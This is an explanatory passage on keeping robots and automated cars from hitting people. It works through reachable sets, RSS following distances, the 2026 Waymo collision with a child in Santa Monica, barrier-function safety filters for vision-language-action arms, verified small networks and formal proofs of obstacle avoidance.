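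After three seconds the disc covers about 72 square metres, so one person standing in an ordinary corridor would block its whole width for several metres. In a crowd, a robot that kept out of every disc might not move at all, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

The alternative is to predict how a person is likely to move. Suppose software expects a walker to continue in the same direction and estimates from past recordings that the error after one second has a standard deviation of 0.25 m both forwards and sideways. A circle of radius 0.61 m around the predicted point would then contain the person 95% of the time. It covers about a seventh of the area of the disc for the same moment, so the robot can pass much closer. But one person in twenty will be outside the circle, or about ten a day for a robot that passes 200 people daily, though most of those ten would be nowhere near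 its path.

The figure of 95% also holds only for people who move like those in the recordings. Someone who turns back for a dropped glove, or a child who runs after a ball, is hard to predict and most important to avoid. It makes sense to use likely motion to choose a route that rarely brings the robot close to anyone, and reachable sets to decide whether it can still stop. Since the stopping decision covers only a few tenths of a second, the sets stay small enough to be useful.

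Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built shields for robot arms on this principle. Before each short step, the shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the intended motion. It then calculates the space the arm would sweep before coming to rest, and everywhere any part of the person's body could reach by then. If the two never overlap at the same time, the arm may take the step. Otherwise, the shield carries out the braking manoeuvre it verified in the previous step.

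If an arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and each step lasts 0.01 seconds, the calculation covers 0.31 seconds, in which a walking person moves 0.50 m. If the position measurement is already 0.1 seconds old, the set of positions the person could reach has to extend to 0.66 m. The arm starts at rest, and each new step requires an approved way of stopping, so it always has one available. This holds even if a learned policy proposes the motion, provided the tracking system detects everyone in reach and the arm brakes as modelled.

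A strict version of such a shield stops the arm whenever someone could touch it, so the arm could not hand anyone a tool. Althoff's group has therefore also developed versions that let the arm keep moving if its speed or energy at contact would be low enough. These versions again require force limits for each body region, which again raises the problem of knowing whose body the arm would touch.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

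Cars can't apply the strict version of passive safety either. An oncoming driver could cross the centre line at any moment, and a car that allowed for this could never drive past oncoming traffic. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which instead assumes that other road users behave within reasonable limits. RSS turns common rules of careful driving into formulas. No collisions would occur if everyone followed these rules, and an automated car that follows them is not to blame for a collision caused by someone else breaking them.

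The formula for following another car shows how this works. Suppose the rear car drives at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. In the worst case allowed, the front car brakes at *B*, while the rear car first accelerates at *a* for its response time ρ and then brakes at no less than *b*. The rear car must keep a distance of

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Take two cars at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². The required distance is 25.7 m, or a gap of 1.7 seconds. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 15.0 m.

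The main criticism is that the formulas, though sound, don't specify which assumed values are reasonable. A company can make its car seem safe or make it drive more briskly by choosing different numbers. Philip Koopman and colleagues have pointed out that real braking also varies with the road surface, the slope and the condition of the car. If a wet road limits the rear car in the first example to braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 10.7 m more than the formula allows. A car could use cautious values everywhere, but other drivers would then keep cutting into the gap ahead of it.

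Under RSS, a car can also be judged blameless when it hits someone. That may help a court, but it doesn't show that the car is safe, which matters most with children, who often don't behave reasonably. Where visibility is limited, RSS requires the car to allow for hidden road users moving at reasonable speeds. If a child runs out faster than the assumed speed, the guarantee doesn't cover the collision.

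### A child behind a parked car

Reachable sets can be extended to people the sensors haven't detected. The software computes a reachable set for a person who may be standing just behind each parked vehicle and may run out. Suppose the hidden person is 1 m from the car's path and runs at 3 m/s. The car then has a third of a second to stop. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 0.93 m/s or less, which is slower than walking. If the hidden person is 2 m from the path, the permitted speed is 3.3 m/s, or about 7 miles per hour. No driver goes this slowly past every parked car, so a designer has to decide where a hidden child is likely enough to justify slowing down this much.

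At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, during school drop-off, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, the car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned onto a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

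Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. NTSB's report gives no impact speed, so that figure relies on Waymo's account. Waymo adds that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The Robot Report pointed out that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

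By a rough calculation, the car needed about another half metre to stop when it hit the girl. The calculation assumes that the car reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked at 7 m/s². From 17 miles per hour, or 7.6 metres per second, it would travel 1.5 m before braking and 7.6²/14 = 4.1 m while braking, for a total of 5.6 m. It was still moving at 6 miles per hour on contact, so it would have travelled about 5.1 m since the girl came into view.

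A lower approach speed would probably have prevented the collision. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. In slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour, the square falls by 17² − 6² = 253. For a car that starts at 15 miles per hour, the square is only 225, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This holds for any steady braking strength, provided that Waymo's figure is right and the girl had appeared at the same distance. The car was within the 25-mile-per-hour limit of the school zone where it hit her, but 17 miles per hour would have been over the limit in the 15-mile-per-hour zone that ended about 40 feet earlier.

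Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers only the response after the girl appeared, not whether a careful driver would have been travelling more slowly to begin with. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, focuses on this question. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and says the investigation is meant to determine whether the car showed appropriate caution. It describes the SUV as double-parked, while NTSB describes vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The difference could matter for the software, since doors open and children get out when cars queue outside a school.

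NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's reply to the agency, NHTSA has since asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome. NTSB had not determined the probable cause in its preliminary report. Federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

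### When stopping is unsafe

Where and how a robot stops also affects safety, although everything so far treats a stationary robot as safe. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. Each stationary car satisfied passive safety but could have blocked a fire engine. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in much greater danger than one that keeps moving.

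A planner can handle some of these cases by marking places where the robot must not stop. For example, a car 5 m long should check that there are at least 5 m of free road beyond a railway crossing before it enters. If the queue ahead leaves less room than that, the car should wait in front of the rails, because the usual emergency manoeuvre is to stop, which could leave the car on the crossing.

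After a collision, both stopping and moving can cause harm. An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table may keep pressing if its brakes lock, so it must be able to back off or let a person push it away. Moving off can be worse, as in San Francisco in 2023, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. NHTSA is examining that response too.

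How a machine stops also matters. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops that cut the power at once, stops that brake under control and then cut it, and stops that brake under control and leave it on. Cutting the power at once may be best for a saw, but an arm carrying a pane of glass with suction cups might drop it on someone's foot if the pump lost power, and a walking robot might fall.

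A power failure can cause the same accident without any command to stop. *Failing Gracefully*, an anonymous paper on household robots, treats such failures as inevitable and undetectable, and tries to choose motions that do little damage if one happens partway. A robot with a bottle of hot water, for example, would carry it on the side away from a person instead of past their shoulder. At each point *x* of a path, the planner adds to the ordinary cost of moving

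*w* Σ *P*(*x*) · *S*,

where the sum covers every pairing of a part of the robot or its load with an object or person nearby. *P* is the probability that a failure at *x* would make the two interact harmfully, *S* is how severe that would be, and *w* determines how much efficiency the robot gives up for safety.

The paper estimates *P* by drawing a box around the carried object and another around whatever is below, then measuring how much they overlap as seen from above. A mug 8 cm square that is half over the edge of a laptop overlaps it by 32 square centimetres, which is half the mug's area, so *P* is 0.5. With a severity of 10, the position adds 5*w* to the cost.

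To test this, the researchers built FailBench, a simulator that can make joints, sensors or grippers fail during a motion. The published experiment covers only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object across a table along four different paths, 60 times each, with a 25% chance per run of dropping it at a random moment:

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost (*w* = 1) | Average harm observed |
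|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

*Failing Gracefully* concludes that the predictions generally agree with the observations. This holds for paths 3 and 4, but the harm was nearly ten times the prediction on path 1 and thirteen times on path 2. A planner that minimised the total cost would have chosen path 2, which did the most damage. Raising *w* from 1 to 1.2 would have made it choose path 3, which is barely longer and caused a fourteenth of the harm. With about 15 drops expected per path, a few unlucky ones could account for much of the difference.

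The overlap rule also does not account for where a falling object lands. If a hand moving sideways at 1 metre per second lets go of a mug half a metre above the table, the mug falls for 0.32 seconds and lands 0.32 metres further on, possibly on something that was never beneath the hand. It may then bounce or roll. Someone must also specify in advance how much damage each object would suffer, and in the experiment the researchers set those values by hand. They suggest that in a real home a model trained on images and text could estimate them. If the model underestimated the damage to an object, the robot could carry hot soup over it.

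## Overriding an unsafe command while the robot runs

A vision-language-action policy, which goes straight from images to motions, may never call a planner, so nothing compares its motions with an obstacle model unless engineers add a separate check. Training on collision-free examples helps mainly with hazards like those in the examples. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a policy called π0.5 in simulation without a separate collision check. It completed 63% of its tasks, but in 66% of the runs it disturbed an object unrelated to the task.

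Unlike a planner, a policy cannot search for another path when one is rejected. Running it again is slow and may produce the same motion. π0.5, for example, returns ten short commands at a time and takes 177 milliseconds to compute them on a laptop, even after optimisation. A safety filter instead changes each command just enough to satisfy the constraint and passes it to the motors. The filter in this study needed about 2 milliseconds per command. It works with any policy that outputs the same kind of command and can protect an object that nobody considered during training.

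### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive while the robot respects a limit, combined with a rule about how quickly *h* may fall.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from an obstacle. If *d* is the distance in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.3. The rule is that *h* may fall at a rate of no more than 2*h* per second, where the number 2 is called the gain. A robot that approaches at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes

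*v* ≤ 2*h* = 2(*d* − 0.3).

At a distance of 0.8 m, the robot may approach at up to 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. If the policy commands 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.6 m/s unchanged.

The limit tightens as the robot gets closer. A robot that always drives at the limit has *h* = 0.5*e*^(−2*t*) after *t* seconds, which is 0.07 m after one second and 0.01 m after two, so it approaches the 0.3 m line without ever crossing it.

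This holds only if the measured distance is right. If the sensor reads 0.15 m too long, a reading of 0.8 m means the obstacle is really 0.65 m away. The correct limit is then 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 metres per second, but the filter allows 1.0. With the same error all the way, the robot stops 0.15 m from the obstacle, and an error of more than 0.3 m would let the robot hit it. Engineers can compensate by adding 0.15 m of padding, which moves the line to 0.45 m. A higher gain lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it also multiplies the effect of the error. At a gain of 4, the same misreading makes the limit 0.6 metres per second too high instead of 0.3.

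The rule should also account for the obstacle's movement. If a person walks towards the robot at *w*, then *h* falls at the rate *v* + *w*, and the limit becomes *v* ≤ 2*h* − *w*. For a person 0.8 m away who is walking at 1.6 metres per second, the limit is −0.6, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. A filter that treats the person as stationary would let it advance at 1.0 metres per second.

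### The quadratic program

For a real robot, the state *x* may include many joint angles and speeds, and the command *u* has several components. Engineers write the robot's motion as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*,

where *f* is how the state changes without a command and *G* is the effect of the command. If the policy asks for *u*₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all commands *u* that the motors can carry out,

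subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*) + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

The first line selects the command closest to the policy's. In the second, ∇*h* measures how *h* changes with each part of the state, so the product is the rate at which *h* changes over time, and γ is the gain. Because the first line is quadratic and the constraint is linear in *u*, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in milliseconds.

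For example, suppose a wheeled robot that can move in any direction has an obstacle 0.8 m straight ahead. The policy commands 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the left. The constraint limits only forward speed, so the filter reduces that to 1.0 m/s and leaves the leftward speed at 0.4 m/s.

If a robot starts with *h* at zero or above, a theorem guarantees that *h* stays at or above zero as long as the filter runs. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists three conditions for this guarantee: in every state the motors must be strong enough to satisfy the constraint, the program must always have a solution, and the states with *h* ≥ 0 must not include any collision.

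The program can have no solution when a robot has to avoid several things at once, as with the two trolleys approaching from opposite ends of a corridor. A common remedy is to allow a small violation *s* of the constraint and add a large penalty, such as 1,000*s*², to the quantity that the program minimises. The program then always has a solution, but the guarantee applies only while *s* is zero. In the corridor, the robot would come almost to a stop between the two trolleys.

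### Filters that account for braking

The distance rule is flawed for any robot that can't change its speed instantly. At 2.3 m from a wall, *h* is 2 m and the rule allows 4 m/s. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop from that speed, so it is already in what Fraichard called an inevitable collision state, even though it satisfies the rule.

A reachability-based filter replaces the distance with a value *V*(*x*) that takes braking into account. *V* is the smallest clearance the robot will have from now on if it uses the best possible commands. For a robot heading straight for a wall at distance *p* and speed *v*, with braking *a*, the best command is to brake fully, so

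*V* = *p* − *v*²/2*a*.

At 2.3 m and 4 m/s, *V* is −1.7, which correctly marks a collision as unavoidable. *V* is negative in exactly the model's inevitable collision states, and the filter can use it in place of *h* in the quadratic program.

Few robots have such a simple formula. For the others, software calculates *V* on a grid of states, which grows quickly as state variables are added. Derajić needed 1.28 million grid points for one wheeled robot and one pedestrian, a problem with four state variables, and the calculation took about ten seconds on a graphics card. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables (seven angles and seven speeds). With only 20 values for each, the grid would have more than a billion billion points.

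Neural networks can approximate *V*, but an error could mark a collision as safe. Derajić reduces this risk by having the network estimate only how much to subtract from the present clearance, which *V* can never exceed. The network's design prevents this amount from being negative, so even a large error can't mark a position inside a modelled obstacle as safe. The network can still subtract too little and leave the robot without enough room to brake.

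In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) generate training data without a grid. In theory, the best evasive command is nearly always an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering to one side. Their software therefore searches only sequences of extreme commands and keeps the most promising few hundred at each step. They tested the method on 15 simulated systems with up to 13 state variables. According to the dissertation, on average fewer than 1.2% of the states that the trained networks classified as safe led to a violation. That is good accuracy for a network, but a robot relying on one still has no strict guarantee of safety.

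Tests in simulated crowds suggest how much the extra computation helps. In one of Derajić's tests, a drone flew at a constant height among 20 pedestrians who didn't try to avoid it. It reached its goal without a collision in about 91% of 100 scenarios with a filter based on reachability, compared with 79% with a filter based on distance. Both filters solved a quadratic program with the same limits on acceleration, though differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. A ground robot that couldn't drive slower than 0.25 metres per second succeeded in 82% of scenarios among 15 pedestrians. Derajić gives three likely reasons for its failures. Several people could together block every escape route even though the robot could have avoided each of them alone, some people turned more sharply than the model allowed, and the robot detected people only within 3.3 metres.

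### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can also discard a command instead of adjusting it, and hand control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified for a defined set of states. The backup might, for example, brake the robot to a halt. The shields that Althoff's group built for robot arms work this way. They let a command through only if the arm could still brake safely afterwards, and otherwise they brake the arm.

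A switching filter overrides the policy later than a distance rule does but stops the robot more abruptly, so the two feel different to anyone standing nearby. Suppose a policy drives the robot at 1 m/s towards an obstacle it must stay 0.3 m away from, and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². A distance rule with a gain of 2 begins to slow the robot 0.5 m before that limit. A switching filter lets it continue at full speed until about 0.25 m before the limit, then brakes as hard as it can.

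Checking one manoeuvre is much easier than calculating the best one from every state, so switching is practical for arms with many joints. Like the approximations that Bekris reviews, the switching filter rejects some states from which only a swerve would avoid a collision, although a reachability filter would allow them.

Both methods can fail when the obstacle model changes between steps. A braking manoeuvre that was safe a moment ago may not be safe after a person steps out from behind a pillar. Derajić shows that proving each set of safe states separately is not enough, because the robot's current state must also be safe under the new model. This requires sensors that detect obstacles from far enough away. They cannot do so when something blocks their view, as happened with a car and a hidden child in Santa Monica.

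### Guarding an arm around a moving object

When a robot arm reaches for a dish, its gripper may clear a glass that its forearm then knocks over. AEGIS, a filter for vision-language-action policies, guards only the gripper and locates the hazard once, at the start of the task. Agarwal built on AEGIS to cover more of the arm and track moving hazards.

At the start, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, based on the instruction and a camera image. A detector finds that object in the images, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses its depth points. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter keeps a plane between each of these five ellipsoids and the hazard, much as in the proofs by Amice and colleagues. The distance from each plane to the hazard serves as *h*, so the quadratic program has five constraints. The program runs 20 times a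 second. Every fifth time, the software measures how far the hazard has shifted in the camera image and moves its ellipsoid to match, without changing the ellipsoid's shape or orientation.

For stationary hazards, Agarwal used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 32 simulated table-top scenes, each with an object that the arm must not disturb. Without a filter, π0.5 disturbed the object in 83% of 1,600 runs. AEGIS lowered this to 31%, and the new filter lowered it to 27%. For moving hazards, Agarwal adapted these scenes into six conditions with 624 runs each. The hazard always moves at 50 millimetres per second. It moves away once and stops in the escape conditions, goes back and forth in the shuttle condition, and circles in the orbit condition.

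| Hazard's motion | Disturbed, no filter | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% |
| Orbit, 25 mm radius | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |

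AEGIS does nearly as well as the new filter when the hazard stays still, but much worse when the hazard moves 50 or 150 mm from where AEGIS located it. The arm completed 61.38% of its tasks with the new filter and 62.93% without one, which is not a statistically significant difference. The filter raised the share of runs in which the arm completed the task without disturbing the hazard from 29.35% to 50.43%.

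The filter also worked on a physical SO-101, a small table-top arm. The arm did placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or a box across its path. It touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

In the simulated results, SafeLIBERO counts a collision if the hazard moves more than 1 mm in total along the three axes, whether or not the arm touched it. By the stricter measure of recorded contact between arm and hazard, the average fell from 53.85% to 13.17%, a reduction of three-quarters, compared with just over half by the 1 mm measure. The remaining disturbances were also milder. In the stationary scenes, they typically moved the hazard 33 mm when the filter guarded all five parts, compared with 148 mm for the unfiltered arm. Contact and distance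 matter more than a 1 mm shift when the hazard is a glass of water, but even a light touch would be too much when it is a person holding a scalpel.

### Where the protection is lost

A filter with a 27% failure rate is a long way from the theorem's promise that the robot never breaks the limit. Agarwal looked for the causes by giving the filter better or worse information about the hazard in the condition with the longest escape:

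| Information about the hazard | Runs with a disturbance |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Position measured once, at the start | 30.29% |
| Position tracked by camera (the complete system) | 22.44% |
| Shape from the camera, exact motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape and exact motion | 18.43% |

Tracking the hazard prevents many disturbances, although the second row also used a different description to find the object, so the comparison isn't exact. In the last row, the arm disturbed the hazard in 18% of the runs even with perfect information. Imperfect perception therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 22 percentage points, and a better camera wouldn't solve most of the problem. Some of the rest may come from the elbow and upper arm, which have no ellipsoids. Coverage matters, since extending it from the gripper to the wrist and forearm lowered the rate in the stationary scenes from 31.31%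 to 25.19%.

Updating the hazard's position at every step gave about the same results as updating it once a second, and the results became clearly worse only at intervals of two seconds or more. At every rate, the tracker was off by almost 50 mm, about as far as the hazard moves in a second. Running the detector again during the task was no better than measuring once, because the software rejected any new position more than 50 mm from the last one it had accepted. The rule was meant to stop the ellipsoid from jumping to another object, but it also rejected correct measurements.

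In 6 of the 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall rate was the same with these names as with corrected ones, so it does not reflect this error. The quadratic program cannot detect such a mistake.

The model of the robot's shape matters as much here as in ordinary collision checking. A competing filter, OSCBF, disturbed the moving hazards in 49% of the runs, but the spheres it used to model the robot did not reach the open fingertips. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a larger sphere for OSCBF, its disturbance rate in the longest escape condition fell from 32% to 26%, not significantly different from the new filter's 22%. A filter's ranking can therefore depend partly on how much it pads its shapes.

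### Comparing the system with the theorem

The tested system departs from nearly every assumption behind the guarantee:

| The theorem assumes that | In Agarwal's system |
|---|---|
| The hazard stays still | It moves, and the program has no term for its speed |
| The filter has the exact shape and position | It has estimates from a camera |
| The links move as modelled | The filter predicts their motion from the gripper's command, and the arm's controller can move them differently |
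| The filter corrects the command continuously | Each command lasts 50 milliseconds |
| The program always has a solution | If it has none, the original command goes through |

Agarwal states these differences and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee of the theorem. Some of the differences are harmless at the speeds tested. For example, a hazard moving at 50 mm per second covers 12.5 mm between two position updates, which is small compared with the tracking error. A person's hand moving at 1 metre per second would cover 250 mm in the same time.

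The last row of the table is more worrying. When the program has no solution, the policy's command goes through, and it must violate a constraint, because otherwise it would itself be a solution. Standing still satisfies the program as long as every *h* is at least zero. Apart from numerical failures, the program can therefore become unsolvable only after the hazard's ellipsoid has crossed one of the separating planes, when the arm may be about to hit the hazard. The filter thus stops intervening when people would most expect it to act. Agarwal logs these events but doesn't report how many there were, and leaves safe fallback behaviour to future work. Penalising violations or switching to braking would be an obvious improvement, although a halted arm can still be hit by something that moves towards it.

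*Can I join you?* (2026) also uses a barrier-function filter, in this case to keep humanoid robots apart as they join a group in which a person steers one of the robots. The filter holds each command until its next update and treats the steered robot as stationary in between. The paper similarly describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee of collision-free behaviour.

### A small network that can be verified

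*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the robot's policy into two parts. A large network interprets the image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers. A much smaller network, with two layers of 32 units, uses this list and readings from a safety sensor to choose the robot's action. Existing tools can analyse the small network but can't verify the large one.

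The indoor robot has three actions: turn left, turn right and drive forward. Its safety sensor is a lidar, whose readings are reduced to 11 distances spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. Five rules forbid certain actions near obstacles. For example, the robot must not drive forward when the three middle distances are all at most 0.2 m. Before deployment, software searches for regions of sensor readings in which the small network never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the large network sends. In those regions, a hallucination in the large network can't make the robot break a rule.

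For the physical robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, the search certified 77.1% of the possible inputs. The certificate is statistical, with 97.6% confidence that errors affect at most 0.5% of the certified region. In the remaining 22.9%, a filter checks each action as the robot runs and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. This is a form of switching, since the filter replaces the whole action rather than adjusting it.

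The robot drove to marked areas in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. In 18 runs with the filter, it had no collisions and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. With the filter off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. In one case, the robot's position tracking failed and it lost its way, but it still avoided the obstacles because the safety rules use only the lidar.

This is a better result than the arm's 3 contacts in 16 runs, even allowing for the small number of runs in both tests, but the task was also much easier. The wheeled robot is a single body on a flat floor, while an arm has to keep several moving links away from a hazard that may be right beside its target. The robot's lidar measures the distance to every obstacle at its height without having to recognise anything, whereas the arm's filter had to name one object, find it in an image and follow it as somebody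 carried it about. The wheeled robot also had a generous margin, moving at most 6 cm between decisions in simulation, less than a third of the 0.2 m at which the rules apply. It could usually turn away, so the filter nearly always had a safe action to choose.

The rules have gaps that this test did not expose. Neighbouring lidar directions are 18 degrees apart, so an object 0.2 m away must be about 12 cm wide to fill all three middle ones. The rule for driving forward, as written, therefore does not cover a chair leg. If obstacles are within 0.2 m on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no command for standing still.

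Corsi and colleagues also set any missing lidar reading to the maximum range of 3 m. A glass door, or a black or mirrored surface that returns no light, would then look like open space, which is the opposite of treating unknown cells cautiously. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantees carry over to the physical robot as long as its sensors are properly calibrated, but this is too optimistic because a perfectly calibrated lidar can still miss glass. The rules also cover only what a distance sensor can measure, which excludes hazards that depend on context, such as a cup left at the edge of a table.

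### Ten trials with pedestrians

Derajić tested a reachability-based filter on a delivery robot in ten trials in which one or two people deliberately crossed its path. The robot detected them with lidar and a stereo camera and ran all computation on board. An ordinary planner that ignored obstacles supplied the commands, so every evasive movement came from the filter. The robot avoided a collision in all ten trials. These appear to be the same trials that Derajić and colleagues report, so they should count only once.

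The filter's measure of safety dropped slightly below zero for a short time as the people passed, which should never happen according to the theorem. Derajić suggests several possible causes, including wheel slip when the robot turns, noisy and late estimates of people's positions, and the robot holding each command until the next calculation. To allow for such errors, Derajić had made the modelled robot and pedestrians 5 cm larger in radius than the real ones, which provided protection when the theorem's guarantee failed.

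These trials show that the filter can run on a real robot near people who get in its way, but not how much it helped, because there were no runs without it or with a different filter. The model also assumed that each pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction, which is reasonable for someone asked to cross a path but less so for a child at play.

### Over-cautious filters

A filter can prevent a collision by stopping the robot from completing its task. In Agarwal's stationary scenes, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with all five ellipsoids. Although the task still fails, much of this increase is an improvement, because in many of those runs the arm would otherwise have knocked the hazard aside.

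A barrier filter doesn't plan ahead, so it can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a post and the policy keeps commanding the robot to go straight on. The filter slows the robot until it stops 0.3 m from the post. It stays there because the closest safe command to "forward" is "stop", and nothing in the program steers it round the post. Some of Derajić's simulated drones got stuck this way without colliding. A planner would have found the detour, so it makes sense to use one wherever an obstacle model is available and to keep the filter for errors that the planner misses.

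The other reason is that the policy may receive no information about the changes. π0.5 issues ten commands at once, covering half a second. Suppose each command should move the gripper 1 cm towards a cup, and the filter cancels four of them because a bottle is too close. When the gripper closes at the end of the sequence, it is 4 cm short and grasps nothing. At its next call, the policy receives an image of the gripper closed beside the cup, a situation that may never have occurred in its training data.

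Replacing a few actions can therefore have a large effect. In a simulated indoor test by Corsi and colleagues, the filter replaced only 1.13% of the actions of a policy built on a vision-language-action model. Collisions fell from 2.7% of the runs to zero, but the success rate dropped from 80.1% to 68.2%. With another policy, the filter replaced 0.12% of the actions and the success rate fell by less than two points. Agarwal simplified π0.5 to make it faster, and the simplified policy did about as well as the original without the filter. It completed 4 percentage points fewer tasks with the filter, so testing a policy alone doesn't show how well it will work with one.

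Agarwal proposes sending the corrected commands back to the policy so that it can plan around them. Shorter command sequences would also help, but the policy would have to run more often, and each call already takes more than three control steps. Engineers could also train the policy with the filter switched on to teach it to make progress within the filter's limits. But if the filter corrects every dangerous command during training, training does little to discourage the policy from producing them, and the policy could become more dangerous than before in cases where the filter guards the wrong object or has no solution.

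## Proving safety and searching for failures in simulation

Before a robot is deployed, its makers can use a computer to study its safeguards by proof or simulation. A proof covers every situation that a model allows, while a simulation runs the robot's software through one situation at a time.

A safety proof for a robot needs a model, assumptions and a property to prove. The model describes how the robot moves and which commands its controller may give. The assumptions set limits on everything the model leaves open, such as sensor errors and the speed of obstacles. The property might be that the distance to every obstacle stays above zero. The proof must show that the property holds for every motion the model and assumptions allow. If the real robot brakes less strongly than the modelled one, the proof is still correct but does not apply to the real robot.

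### A theorem about wheeled robots

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved several such properties for robots that drive forward along arcs. Their model repeats two steps. First the controller brakes fully, keeps a stopped robot still, or accelerates along a new curve, which is allowed only if every obstacle is far enough away. Then the robot moves for up to ε seconds before the controller can act again. The model doesn't specify which permitted option the controller picks, so the proof covers any planner that follows these rules.

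Let *v* be the robot's speed, *b* its braking and *A* its greatest acceleration. With stationary obstacles, the robot may accelerate only if its distance *D* from each of them satisfies

*D* > *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(½*A*ε² + ε*v*).

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The second allows for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for a whole control cycle and then has to brake from a higher speed. For a robot travelling at 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², acceleration of 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the distance is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.105 = 0.4075 m, or about 41 cm. Calculating the worst case step by step gives the same distance. The robot travels 0.105 m in 0.1 seconds and reaches 1.1 m/s, then needs another 1.1²/4 = 0.3025 m to stop.

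The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true however long the robot drives. In this case, the invariant is that the distance to every obstacle is greater than the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*. It holds at the start because the robot is stationary and not touching anything. It also survives each of the three options:

- Braking from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s uses up 9 cm of the gap, but the braking distance shrinks by the same 9 cm, from 25 to 16.
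- Standing still changes nothing.
- The controller may accelerate only when the condition above ensures that the invariant will still hold a cycle later.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of cycles, and the robot never touches an obstacle.

Curves make the arithmetic much harder to automate, because the exact position of a turning robot involves sines and cosines. Mitsch and colleagues avoid these functions by proving that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position. The square extends in each direction as far as the robot could have driven in a straight line. They checked the proofs with a program called KeYmaera, which carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

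The square makes the rule more cautious than necessary. *D* is the larger of the two gaps measured along the *x* and *y* axes, so for an obstacle 55 cm away on the diagonal, *D* is only 39 cm. The robot in the example would have to brake, although the obstacle is well beyond its stopping distance.

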